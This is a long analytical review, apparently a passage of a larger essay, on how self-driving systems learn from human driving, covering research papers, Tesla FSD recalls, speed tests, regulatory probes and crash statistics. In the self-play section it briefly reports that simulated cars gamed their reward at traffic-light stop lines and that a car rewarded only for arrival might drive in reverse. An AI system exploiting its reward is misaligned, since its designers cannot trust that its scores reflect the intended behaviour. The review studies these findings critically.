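Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network on about 60 days of recorded driving. It received a view from above showing lanes, speed limits, traffic lights and other road users, and it predicted the car's path for the next two seconds. With plain cloning, the simulated car got stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street or ran into it. Bansal and his co-authors attributed these failures to accumulating errors rather than to the drivers.

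The team therefore created examples of a car recovering from a bad position. They took a recorded path, shifted the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back to the original one. They also added penalties for overlapping with another road user or leaving the road. In the final version, they dropped the main comparisons with the human's driving for a random half of the examples and relied on the penalties, including one that still kept the car near the recorded path.

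In 20 trials that started off course on a bend, the cloned car never recovered. With only the synthetic examples added, it recovered in about half. This version used the same drivers and no penalties, so the improvement came from reducing compounding error. The final version recovered every time. It hit the parked car in 10 percent of trials, compared with about half for the other versions. But in two trials with a much slower car ahead, it tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road.

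Bansal and colleagues also describe a failure that could be mistaken for a bad habit copied from human drivers. In the recordings, a driver who stops at a stop sign has already begun to slow down, so a network that sees the car's past motion can learn to stop only when the car is already slowing. When that network drives by itself, nothing starts the slowing, so it never stops, even if every driver it learned from did. The team prevented this by hiding the past motion in half of the training examples, and all versions of the network then did well in simple stop-sign tests.

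The paper also suggests applying rules while the car drives. The network gives a probability for each possible next position, so a program could discard positions the car could reach only by breaking the speed limit. This would correct a habit of speeding that all the drivers shared, though the team did not test the method.

Four years later, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their definition of imitation learning assumes that the expert is "an optimal policy", although their introduction acknowledges that human driving in rare situations may not be. Their method maximises

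$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big] .$$

The reward $R$ is zero in ordinary driving and becomes negative when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The number $\lambda$ sets how much imitation counts.

The invented stop sign, where 80 of 100 drivers roll through, shows what this combination does to a habit. If each approach is a single choice, the best policy is

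$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\pi_E(a)}{\mu - R(a)} ,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the drivers' policy and $\mu$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take $\lambda=0.1$. If stopping and rolling earn the same reward, the car rolls through 80 percent of the time, like the drivers. If rolling loses 1 point, the figure falls to 8 percent. But if the engineer rewards progress, and rolling earns 0.1 points more than stopping, it rises to 89 percent. The car thus keeps any habit that the reward does not address, and a reward for something else can strengthen it. The reward that Lu and his co-authors used has no term for traffic rules, and they note that the car inherits its rule-following from the drivers.

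The table shows their results for programs trained on the hardest tenth of the recordings. A failure means the car collided or left the road during a ten-second scene.

| Training | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation, no reward | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
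| Cloning plus reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Closed-loop imitation lets the program drive in a simulator and trains it until its driving resembles the recordings. In the hardest scenes, cloning plus reward failed 38 percent less often than this method, which is the paper's headline figure. Across all scenes, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often, even without a reward. Practice in the simulator seems to have been enough for ordinary traffic, with the safety reward mattering mainly in rare, dangerous situations.

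The reward also made the car slower, which was a problem because the simulator's other vehicles follow their recorded paths and do not brake for it. The team sorted 40 failures from each method. Another vehicle had run into the car in 15 of the failures with reward training and 6 of those with closed-loop imitation.

The cloning program's failure rate in the hardest scenes also depended on which recordings it trained on. It was 9.7 percent with all the recordings, 5.8 percent with the hardest tenth, and 7.7 percent with only the hardest hundredth. All the recordings came from the same fleet, so much of the difference probably reflects how many relevant examples the program saw rather than how well people drove.

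### Separating bad examples from bad copying

One way to find out why a copy fails is to keep the recordings fixed and change only the training. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, did this with nuPlan, the dataset from which NAVSIM takes its scenes. They trained the same small network by cloning and by reinforcement learning, where the reward measured closeness to the human:

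$$r_t = c\,\exp\!\Big(-a\,\frac{\delta_t}{\kappa_t}\Big) + (1-c)\,\exp\!\big(-b\,|v_t - v_t^{\text{human}}|\big) .$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the distance between the car and where the human was at that moment, $v_t$ is speed, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. Dividing by $\kappa_t$, the distance the human covered in the last step, allows larger deviations at higher speeds.

The network's driving score rose from 32 to 87 out of 100 in tests where other cars reacted to it, even though the human was still the standard. Most of the clone's failures in this test therefore came from how it learned rather than from the drivers. This conclusion is slightly weaker because the reinforcement learner also received a fixed penalty for hitting something, leaving the drivable area or straying too far from the human, so the drivers were not its only guide. The clone was also weak, since the best earlier planner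 that learned by imitation had scored 83.

Imitation may also fail because the driver and the car sense different things. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) first shows this in a maze. The expert always knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, but the learner sees the goal only from nearby. The learner needs to explore, but the expert never does, so a learner that clones the expert does worse than it could. When expert and learner had the same view, whether full or restricted, cloning quickly reached the best possible result, which isolates the mismatch in views as the cause.

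The team then trained programs on about 150,000 recorded Waymo scenes and tested them on 44,097 others, restricting what the simulated car could perceive. They compared cloning alone with cloning plus a one-point penalty for each moment the car was in a collision or off the road.

| What the car perceived | Scenes with a collision: cloning | With penalty | Scenes where it left the road: cloning | With penalty |
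|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Only what was within 4 metres | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Other vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

Reducing the car's view to four metres barely increased the clone's collisions, and the clone left the road slightly less often. The penalty also helped when the car perceived everything. These results are weak evidence that differences in sensing cause many of the failures, since a penalty could equally help a car recover from compounding errors. Grislain and colleagues reply that even the full recording differs from what the driver perceived, for example because it has no traffic sounds. That is plausible, but it means the driving experiment has no case in which car and driver perceive the same things.

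In individual drives, cars trained with the penalty braked hard when something came into view, while the human drivers had seen it from further away and slowed gently. Hard braking was the right response for a car that could not see as far, although the drivers had not demonstrated it.

A direct test of the effect of drivers' faults would train the same program on the same amount of data from different drivers. The simulator experiment in *Learning from Human Driving* came closest to this, and the drivers' experience made little difference to the scores. But general driving scores may not reveal a particular habit, so an experiment on rolling through stop signs would have to count full stops.

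### Scoring higher than the recorded driver

Because NAVSIM can also score the human's path, a program can outscore the person it learned from. PaIR-Drive, the method in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, trains two parts separately, to stop imitation and reinforcement learning from pulling one network in different directions. The first part copies the human's path. The second takes that path and proposes changes, such as moving left or slowing down. The simulator gives each altered path a reward $r_i$, and training makes a path more likely if its advantage,

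$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)} ,$$

is positive, meaning that it did better than the average of its group.

The table compares the human's path with PaIR-Drive's altered version of it. The last column shows the gain divided by the points the human had lost.

| Score and scenes | Human | Altered path | Share of lost points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, all test scenes | 94.7 | 95.5 | 15% |
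| Original score, scenes where the human scored below 85 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 9% |
| Extended score, all test scenes | 90.3 | 91.9 | 16% |
| Extended score, scenes where the human scored below 80 | 50.0 | 60.8 | 22% |

The largest gain, 10.8 points, came in scenes chosen because the human did badly, which also left the most room for improvement. As a share of the points lost, the gain in these scenes was only somewhat larger than elsewhere under the extended score, and smaller under the original one. The 10.8 points include corrections an engineer would want. The score for obeying traffic lights rose from 70.4 to 77.5 and the score for lane keeping from 46.2 to 66.5, but one measure of comfort fell from 56.6 to 49.3.

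PaIR-Drive got these results by improving a recorded human path, which a car on the road does not have. When it started instead from a path produced by an imitation program, its best scores were 91.2 and 87.9, below the human's 94.7 and 90.3. Keeping the best of six attempts raised its scores to 94.0 and 89.6, still slightly below the human's.

A more basic objection is that the training reward and the test score measure largely the same things, including safety, staying on the drivable area, progress and comfort. A higher score shows that the training worked as intended, but it isn't independent evidence of better driving. If both measures leave out something important, training can make it worse without lowering the score. In one scene, the car ahead brakes hard and the human driver brakes too. PaIR-Drive changes lane instead, which the paper presents as avoiding a collision without giving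 up progress. The score doesn't measure whether the lane change would alarm a driver in the next lane.

The objection matters less for faults that are bad under almost any goal, such as collisions and leaving the drivable area. PaIR-Drive improved on the imitation program it started from in both respects, raising the collision score from 98.2 to 99.1 and the drivable-area score from 96.2 to 97.6 on scenes it had not trained on. An independent check on contested matters, such as how fast to go, would need a measure not used in training, such as blind ratings by people.

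### Self-play, with and without human data

In self-play, a simulated car learns by driving among copies of itself, which improve as it does. GIGAFLOW (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) was trained this way without human driving data. According to *SPACeR* (2025), it showed that self-play on a large scale can produce robust driving. A program trained without human data cannot pick up drivers' habits, but its behaviour depends heavily on how its designers write the reward. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues report that GIGAFLOW needed nine separately tuned reward terms, as well as random variations in the simulation, to drive naturally and cautiously. They point out that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to get there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

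A hand-written reward therefore replaces the expert's errors with those of the person who wrote it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes cars that learned by self-play, without human demonstrations, on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using ideas from GIGAFLOW. In specially constructed scenarios, they almost always turned from the correct lane and got through intersections without collisions. But they ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. At traffic-light stop lines, they also found ways to earn reward without driving as the designers intended. They performed worse than GIGAFLOW on two standard benchmarks.

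Cornelisse and her co-authors tried to avoid elaborate rewards by adding a little human data. Their cars gained 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a policy to imitate a small set of recordings of human driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play, penalizing it for acting differently from the first policy in the situations it encountered. Self-play provided about 63 years of simulated driving.

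The comparison program, SMART, learns by imitation to predict how road users move. Its strongest version was trained on the full Waymo Open Motion Dataset, 52 days of driving by the recording cars, and then trained further in closed loop. The table gives results for 10,000 new scenes in which all other road users followed their recorded paths. The human-likeness score compares speeds, distances and similar measures with the recordings, and higher is better.

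| Program | Human driving used | Collisions it caused | Left the road | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | Not given |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

With 30 minutes of human driving, the self-play car caused fewer than half as many collisions as the imitation program trained on the full dataset, but it left the road slightly more often and drove less like a human. A shortage of data can make a large difference. SMART caused a collision in 12.5 percent of scenes when trained on 30 minutes of driving, and in 3.3 percent when trained on 30 hours from the same dataset.

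The human data changed how the self-play car drove, but cannot have taught it its basic skills. The clone trained on those 30 minutes reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road in only 37 percent of scenes, while self-play succeeded in about 97 percent with or without the clone's influence. With the human data, the car kept larger gaps, gave way at intersections and took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for self-play alone. Its crashes were also milder, with the share that changed its speed by more than 15 mph falling from 23 to 2 percent. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning favours arriving as soon as possible, whereas people are content to arrive on time.

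The higher rate of leaving the road may come partly from the recordings. When the team replayed the human drivers' exact movements in the simulator, the cars crossed a road edge in 0.8 percent of scenes. Some drivers may have clipped a kerb, or the road edge may be in the wrong place on the map. Rounding the movements to the program's fixed set of actions raised the rate to 1.2 percent.

The advantage over SMART was much smaller in difficult traffic. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the self-play car with 30 minutes of human data caused a collision 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 percent for SMART. In both tests, recordings or simple rules controlled the other road users, so it is unclear how well the car would coordinate with real people.

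The study also provides little evidence about drivers' illegal habits, because the car's listed inputs include lanes, road lines and road edges but not traffic lights or stop signs, and the reward covers neither. If the car could recognise a stop sign, the penalty for differing from the clone would work much like the imitation term that Lu and colleagues used. The car would keep the drivers' habit of rolling through stop signs unless the reward discouraged it, and valuing early arrival would slightly strengthen the habit.

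The team used only the movements of Waymo's own cars, which expert drivers had driven by hand, partly because it could not be sure that surrounding drivers drove well. The dataset is also small enough to check by hand. An engineer could watch all 30 minutes and remove every rolling stop, which would be impractical with 52 days. *SPACeR* instead guides self-play with a large model of human driving. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, that model learned from all 500,000 Waymo scenes, so its examples would be much harder to check.

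### Learning when people take over

When a person supervising an automated car takes control, the recording can show a correction where the car needed one, but not every takeover is right. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assigns a value of 1 to the action the human took and −1 to the action the human overrode, and its program spreads these values to similar situations. If a nervous supervisor brakes for a pedestrian who was never going to step out, the car's sound decision is scored −1.

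*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that people often take over from automated cars too late or unnecessarily. The researchers collected 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In the seconds before a takeover, the recording shows the automated car's driving, so a program that copies the recording learns to repeat the car's mistake before correcting it.

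The team generated alternatives for those seconds. Some moved the human's correction forward by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Others were the car's own plans and random variations of them, in case the takeover had been unnecessary. A second network learned to rank the alternatives. Its training lowered the score of a recorded path that led to a takeover within six seconds, without assuming that any particular alternative was right. The team replaced the recorded path only when an alternative scored clearly higher, which happened about a third of the time. They then retrained the part of the driving program that plans the path.

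They tested the result in computer reconstructions of other real takeovers. A run succeeded if the program produced a valid path and the car hit no road user, obstacle or kerb.

| Training | Another car cuts in | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | Left turn across traffic | All 587 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 86.9% | 40.8% | 42.6% | 70.9% |
| Copying the recordings | 84.9% | 38.8% | 63.8% | 75.3% |
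| Copying the corrected paths | 92.7% | 51.0% | 72.3% | 81.6% |

Copying the takeover recordings helped overall but made the car slightly worse in two kinds of scene. This is consistent with some takeovers being bad examples, but the evidence is weak, because the drops amount to about five scenes with a car cutting in and one with an obstacle. The overall advantage of the corrected paths over plain copying, about 37 scenes, is more convincing.

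Undoing people's delays accounts for only part of that advantage. When Ren and colleagues left out the random variations of the car's own plans but kept the earlier corrections, success fell to 73 percent. When they kept the variations but used only one earlier correction, it was 75 percent. The recordings contain both the car's mistakes and the person's delay, so we can't tell from the experiment how much harm each did.

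The method also changes only the six seconds before the takeover and still treats the rest of the recording, including everything the driver does after taking control, as correct. If a driver takes control to avoid a cyclist and then rolls through the next stop sign, the car learns from both actions, and a test that counts collisions would probably not reveal what it learned at the stop sign.

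## Evidence from cars on public roads

When an automated car breaks a traffic rule on a public road, for example by rolling through a stop sign, it may be repeating something it learned from human drivers. Its designers may instead have chosen to allow the behavior because people do it, or its software may have detected the road incorrectly. A bystander would see the same thing in each case. Distinguishing these explanations requires design documents or logs of what the software detected, and companies rarely publish either.

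### A rolling stop that engineers designed

Tesla's driver-assistance software, called Full Self-Driving (FSD) for most of its history, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because FSD could roll through all-way stops. The company had to explain the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla describes a function named "rolling stop" that it had designed to let the car through without a full halt. This suggests that the behavior was a design choice rather than a bad habit the software had copied from people.

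Drivers had to enable the function in the settings. It worked only at all-way stops and only below 5.6 mph (9 km/h), close to the 10 km/h of the invented example. It also required that the software detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, that visibility be good enough, and that every road into the junction have a limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

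Tesla added its rolling-stop function in a software update in October 2020. It met the regulator twice in January 2022, decided on the recall the day after the second meeting, and then turned the function off with another update. A network that had learned to roll through stop signs from recordings of human drivers would have no explicit list of conditions for doing so and no switch to disable it. Engineers could retrain the network or add a rule that overrides the habit, but they couldn't remove it as easily as Tesla turned off its function.

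The cause was therefore a designer's choice. Human behaviour may well have inspired that choice, since the conditions resemble those in which many drivers would think a full stop pointless, but Tesla gave the regulator no reason for it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla knew of no collisions caused by the function, but this is weak evidence of safety, because a manoeuvre can be much more dangerous than a full stop and still rarely cause a crash.

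A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the software. According to Fortune (2023), the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included incomplete stops, along with going straight from a turn-only lane. Few drivers go straight from such a lane on purpose, which suggests that the software misread the lane. Tesla had committed to keeping the rolling-stop function disabled in later versions, so the incomplete stops probably had another cause, which could be a similar misreading or imitation of human drivers.

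### Whose driving Tesla copies

By early 2023, Tesla was developing a network that learned from video of human drivers how to choose a car's path. *Cars that learn from humans*, a reposted excerpt from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, reports that the project had by then analysed 10 million frames from customers' cars. Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, told Isaacson that the result would be better than an average driver because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Musk told the people who graded the videos to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

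This method assumes that the graders recognise good driving, rather than that the drivers are right. Graders would probably reject a clip in which someone brakes late or drifts out of lane, but they could easily accept one that shows a habit they share. The Uber standard also reflects what passengers notice, and a passenger in a hurry might give five stars to a driver who goes slightly over the speed limit or rolls through an empty junction.

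Tesla also uses trained drivers in Europe, who have driven about 2 million miles by hand to collect what the company calls "Golden Manual" data. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for EU approval, describes the core of FSD as a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans".

Tesla lists no collisions in those 2 million miles. At the rates given in the dossier, European customers driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, would have about 2.3 collisions over the same distance and mix of roads. Drivers no better than these customers would have no collisions about one time in ten. The operators may well be better than average, but a collision count can't show whether they keep to speed limits or stop at stop signs.

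Tesla reports that FSD uses its indicators more than people who drive Teslas by hand, which suggests that it doesn't simply reproduce average driving. Careful selection of training clips could explain this, but so could a separate rule for signalling.

Stop signs remain a relative weakness. Tesla tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities and counted a failure whenever the safety driver had to take over. This happened at 191 of 2,707 stop signs, or 7 percent, compared with 0.3 percent of crosswalks. Of the 24 types of test, only avoiding bus lanes had a lower pass rate. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. The totals don't show whether the safety driver intervened because the car was about to roll through, had missed the sign, or was pulling out at a bad moment. Some rolling stops may also have been counted as passes. A pass is supposed to require obeying the law,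 but a safety driver who sees nothing wrong with a slow roll might not intervene.

### The Belgian speed test

In September 2026, the Belgian group johanna.be, which campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, published a test of FSD on slow streets. The test covered only about 400 km over three days in July, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

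johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that FSD exceeded the limit in 55 percent of the 30 km/h stretches tested in the Brussels region, averaging 44 km/h when it did. In residential zones with a limit of 20 km/h, it was too fast in 42 percent of cases. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids this. Around pedestrians and cyclists it was generally cautious and courteous, and it often gave way when it should.

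Copying human drivers could produce this speeding, because many of them exceed low limits. But the car also showed its driver the wrong limit in the great majority of the 30 km/h zones. Often it recognised the 30 sign but displayed 50, so a later step, perhaps one that used map data, must have replaced the camera's correct reading. If the car was also using 50 as the limit for its own driving, it was within that limit at 44 km/h.

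Comparing the stretches where the display was right with those where it was wrong would help separate these explanations. If the car kept to 30 whenever it displayed 30, the wrong display would explain most of the speeding. If it drove at 44 whichever limit it displayed, imitation or a deliberate allowance would be more likely.

The overtaking may have a different cause. According to johanna.be, FSD failed to recognise the special rules of cycle streets. On an ordinary street, passing a cyclist with enough room is legal and normal. A network that learned mostly from ordinary streets could therefore break the law on a cycle street by copying good driving.

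Tesla did not respond to Reuters about the test. Earlier that month, it had said in a study that its cars do not speed excessively and that they match the surrounding traffic. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that first approved FSD in Europe, said it would consider the report as part of its monitoring. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD "a learning system" and said the driver "remains 100% responsible", though that responsibility is harder to exercise when the screen displays 50 in a 30 zone.

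### Speeding by permission

Tesla asked European regulators for exemptions, including one that would allow FSD to drive at a speed suited to the surrounding traffic, even above the limit it had detected. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, explains that the car adapts to other traffic if the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. A June report in Claims Journal (2026) describes this setting, called "Contextual Max Speed", and another called "Speed Offset", which allows speeds above the legal limit. American drivers can choose among modes with names such as "Chill", "Hurry" and "Mad Max".

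A car that matches the speed of surrounding traffic is imitating other drivers without needing training data. If the cars around it are going 44 in a 30 zone, it will go about that fast too, even if the drivers in its training clips obeyed the limit. Its designers have in effect assumed that nearby drivers have chosen the right speed.

Tesla supported its request with 708 randomly selected moments from European test drives when FSD was above the speed limit it had determined and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way. Excluding slow traffic left 680 cases. In 98 percent of them, the car was no faster than the median of the vehicles around it, and it was never faster than the fastest. This is good evidence that the car follows traffic, but it can't show how often the car speeds, because Tesla included only moments when it was already over that limit. The sample also leaves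 out empty roads. Around Brussels, johanna.be measured even higher average speeds when traffic flowed freely, so faster cars nearby are unlikely to explain all of the speeding.

On 3 November 2026, RDW announced that it had approved Tesla's request to cut the most that FSD may exceed a speed limit in Europe from 50 percent to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a 30 km/h street, the old margin allowed 45 km/h, close to the average of 44 km/h that johanna.be measured, and the new one allows 33 km/h. But if the system wrongly registers the limit as 50 km/h, it can still drive at 55 km/h.

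If someone repeated the Brussels drives with a version that differed only in this margin, the drop in speed would show how much of the speeding came from the wider margin. If the car still went above 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, the cause would have to be that it used the wrong limit or exceeded its cap.

European approval is still undecided. The Netherlands approved the system in April 2026, and Italy's endorsement in November brought the total to 12 of the 27 member states, three short of the number Tesla needs (Prior, 2026, *Foreign Policy Journal*). Some governments accepted the risk of speeding because the driver remains responsible, but Sweden, Finland and Norway raised concerns about it. The European Transport Safety Council objected in a letter to ministers that drivers can set the system "by design" to help them exceed the limit. It also asked how regulators had assessed the danger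 of drivers relying on the system too much.

The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a draft agenda for 15 December lists a possible EU-wide vote on it for the first time. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reported on 2 December that the European Commission wants safety-related changes before it grants approval.

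### Faults that few drivers would teach

Some of FSD's faults are hard to blame on human examples. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) used the system on Australian roads for 100 days. The car began weaving from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge that ordinary drivers cross without thinking. The researchers blame road markings and layouts that people read more easily than the software does. Small steering errors that compound could also contribute.

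Limits that apply only at certain times caused even more trouble. The researchers had to intervene more than 90 percent of the time, and one evening the car obeyed a school-zone limit long after school had finished. Dislike of school-zone limits would explain why a driver ignored them in the afternoon, but not why a driver obeyed one in the evening. Tesla reports passing 649 of 652 school-zone tests on its European routes. Differences in signs, or in how often a limit depends on the time, may explain the different results.

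In the United States, NHTSA is reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The Queensland results make misreading a plausible explanation, but the cars could also be imitating human drivers, who speed past schools too.

A larger NHTSA investigation concerns traffic violations by cars using FSD, including running red lights. It opened on 7 October 2025 and covers an estimated 2.9 million vehicles (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). The agency then had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Carrier Management, 2025). In six reports, a car ran a red light and then crashed.

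Human drivers also run red lights, so the software could have learned to do so by imitation. To test this, investigators would need to know what colour the software registered. If it registered green, the fault lay in perception. If it registered red and the car still went, the network might have learned this from people or made a planning error that no driver had shown it. Tesla's records are evidently difficult to search. In January 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February to answer two of its questions, after the company said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand (NHTSA, 2026). Later that year, CBT News listed the investigation as still active.

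NHTSA is separately investigating whether FSD detects and responds properly to poor visibility, which is a question about perception. It has upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis and has recorded nine crashes, one of them fatal.

Waymo's driverless taxis also do things that few people would have demonstrated. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes one that drove over an exploding firework in San Francisco with two passengers inside. In Austin, as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting. These situations are rare, so the cars may have had too few examples of them.

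### The attentive driver as a standard

Waymo trained networks on recordings of human driving in its ChauffeurNet study. It also compares its cars with a simulated attentive human driver to judge how well they avoid collisions. Waymo (2026) describes two such models. NIEON estimates when a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict would react to a threat. Waymo developed the newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), with the Delft University of Technology and announced it in June 2026.

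ReD simulates the whole response. As a situation develops, the simulated driver updates its beliefs about what other road users intend, then decides whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also slow down early to avoid danger, whereas many older models deal only with last-second reactions. Both of Waymo's models rest on the theory that people act to minimise surprise, the mismatch between what they expect and what happens. Waymo can apply ReD automatically to large numbers of simulated conflicts. The company likens the model to a crash dummy for behaviour, according to *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026).

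An attentive driver is a much stricter standard than an average one. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, stops after about 28 metres. A driver who spends an extra second looking at a phone needs about 42 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 34 km/h. If one driver in five is looking at a phone, drivers hit the pedestrian 20 percent of the time. A machine that hit the pedestrian 10 percent of the time would do so half as often as the average driver, but it would still be worse than an attentive driver, who always stops in time.

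The average driver's record therefore includes lapses that nobody would defend, and the designers of a reference model leave them out on purpose. They also have to decide what else to leave out. An attentive driver may still choose to do 44 in a 30 zone, and a model that covers only the reaction to a threat takes the driver's earlier choice of speed as given. Waymo describes ReD as "careful and competent", which reflects an assumption about good driving that recordings alone could not supply. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can examine how it built that assumption in.

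### What crash rates measure

Tesla's crash figures compare FSD with people driving Teslas. In July 2026, the company said that FSD had had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving in five European countries since April. Thai (2026) reports that the figure covers 65 million km and was calculated using Tesla's own method. The table, from the dossier for European regulators, shows major collisions, such as those that deploy an airbag, per million miles in 2025. Both groups of human drivers drove cars with active safety features.

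| Type of road | People, North America | FSD, North America | People, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Main urban road | 0.459 | 0.144 | 0.252 |
| Connecting street | 0.760 | 0.383 | 0.454 |
| Local street | 0.999 | 0.597 | 0.619 |

FSD had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions than drivers in North America, depending on the type of road. Compared with drivers in Europe, it had no advantage on highways and no statistically clear one on local streets. The European comparison may be unfair to FSD, which drove on North American roads, where people also crash more often. Still, the result depends heavily on which drivers and cars FSD is compared with. Against North American drivers in cars without active safety features, the reduction was 71 to 90 percent. The Dutch regulator, RDW, used recent Tesla models without FSD as the baseline for its own assessment (*Explanation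 of the type approval of FSD Supervised*).

The main weakness of Tesla's method, which the company acknowledges, is that it separates the figures by type of road but not by weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers decide when to turn FSD on, and if they prefer to drive themselves through snow or roadworks, the collision rate for manual driving will look worse for that reason alone. Tesla tells readers not to treat the comparisons as causal estimates. FSD also has a person ready to take over, so its collision rate measures the combined performance of the software and its supervisor.

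Tests with trained supervisors in Europe avoid some of these problems but are too small to support firm conclusions. FSD covered about a million miles with no collisions that Tesla attributed to the software. European customers driving by hand would be expected to have about one collision, major or minor, over the same distance and mix of roads, so a system that was only as safe as they are would have none about a third of the time.

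The collision rates still make it plausible that supervised FSD crashes less often than human drivers do in the conditions where people use it, but they can't show whether the software learned people's faults. Suppose that human drivers have ten crashes over some distance, six because they weren't looking and four because they were speeding. Software that always looked but had copied their speeding exactly would have only the four speeding crashes, or 60 percent fewer.

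Better sensors, emergency braking and training in simulation could also reduce crashes, whatever the quality of the recorded driving. Isolating the effect of the recordings would again require training the same system on recordings of different drivers. Tesla already grades its clips, so it could train one version on the highest-rated driving and another on an ungraded sample.

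## What driving habits reveal about what people value

To choose better recordings, someone has to say which driving is better. The people who will ride in the car are the obvious ones to ask, but the driving they say they want often differs from how they drive.

### Drivers in the passenger seat

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the common assumption that a car should drive the way its owner does. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. In a later session they rode along parts of the route as passengers and rated four styles of driving: their own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the team had prepared. The team didn't tell the students that one style was their own, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing out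 wobbles in the steering.

The team measured how defensive each style was using features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, and most didn't realise it. Depending on the driving task, 80 to 93 percent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 percent were wrong about which style that was. The style they believed was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their real style.

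This study is small, and the difference was significant in two of the four tasks. In one task, which involved changing lanes around a slowing car, the students on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. The statistical test also counted each student's choice on each task separately, which makes the result look more certain than a sample of 15 people justifies. And because the students could choose only among four styles, the study can't show how much more caution they wanted.

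The high correlation has two possible explanations. People may want a car to drive the way they believe they drive, or they may like a style for other reasons and then come to believe they drive that way. In both cases, a program that learned from their actual driving would miss what they wanted.

A later study, described in Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, asked people 46 questions about their driving and their expectations of self-driving cars. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. People who trusted the technology expected a car that behaved more like them. The study relied on participants' descriptions of their own driving, so it supports the preference for caution but doesn't test whether people drive the way they say they do.

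People who want a car to drive more cautiously than they do may still be driving well by their own standards. Basu and colleagues point to earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. A passenger can't brake, and may reasonably want a larger gap to the car ahead than a driver would. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could therefore recover a driver's reward function perfectly, and a car using it could still give the same person an unpleasant ride.

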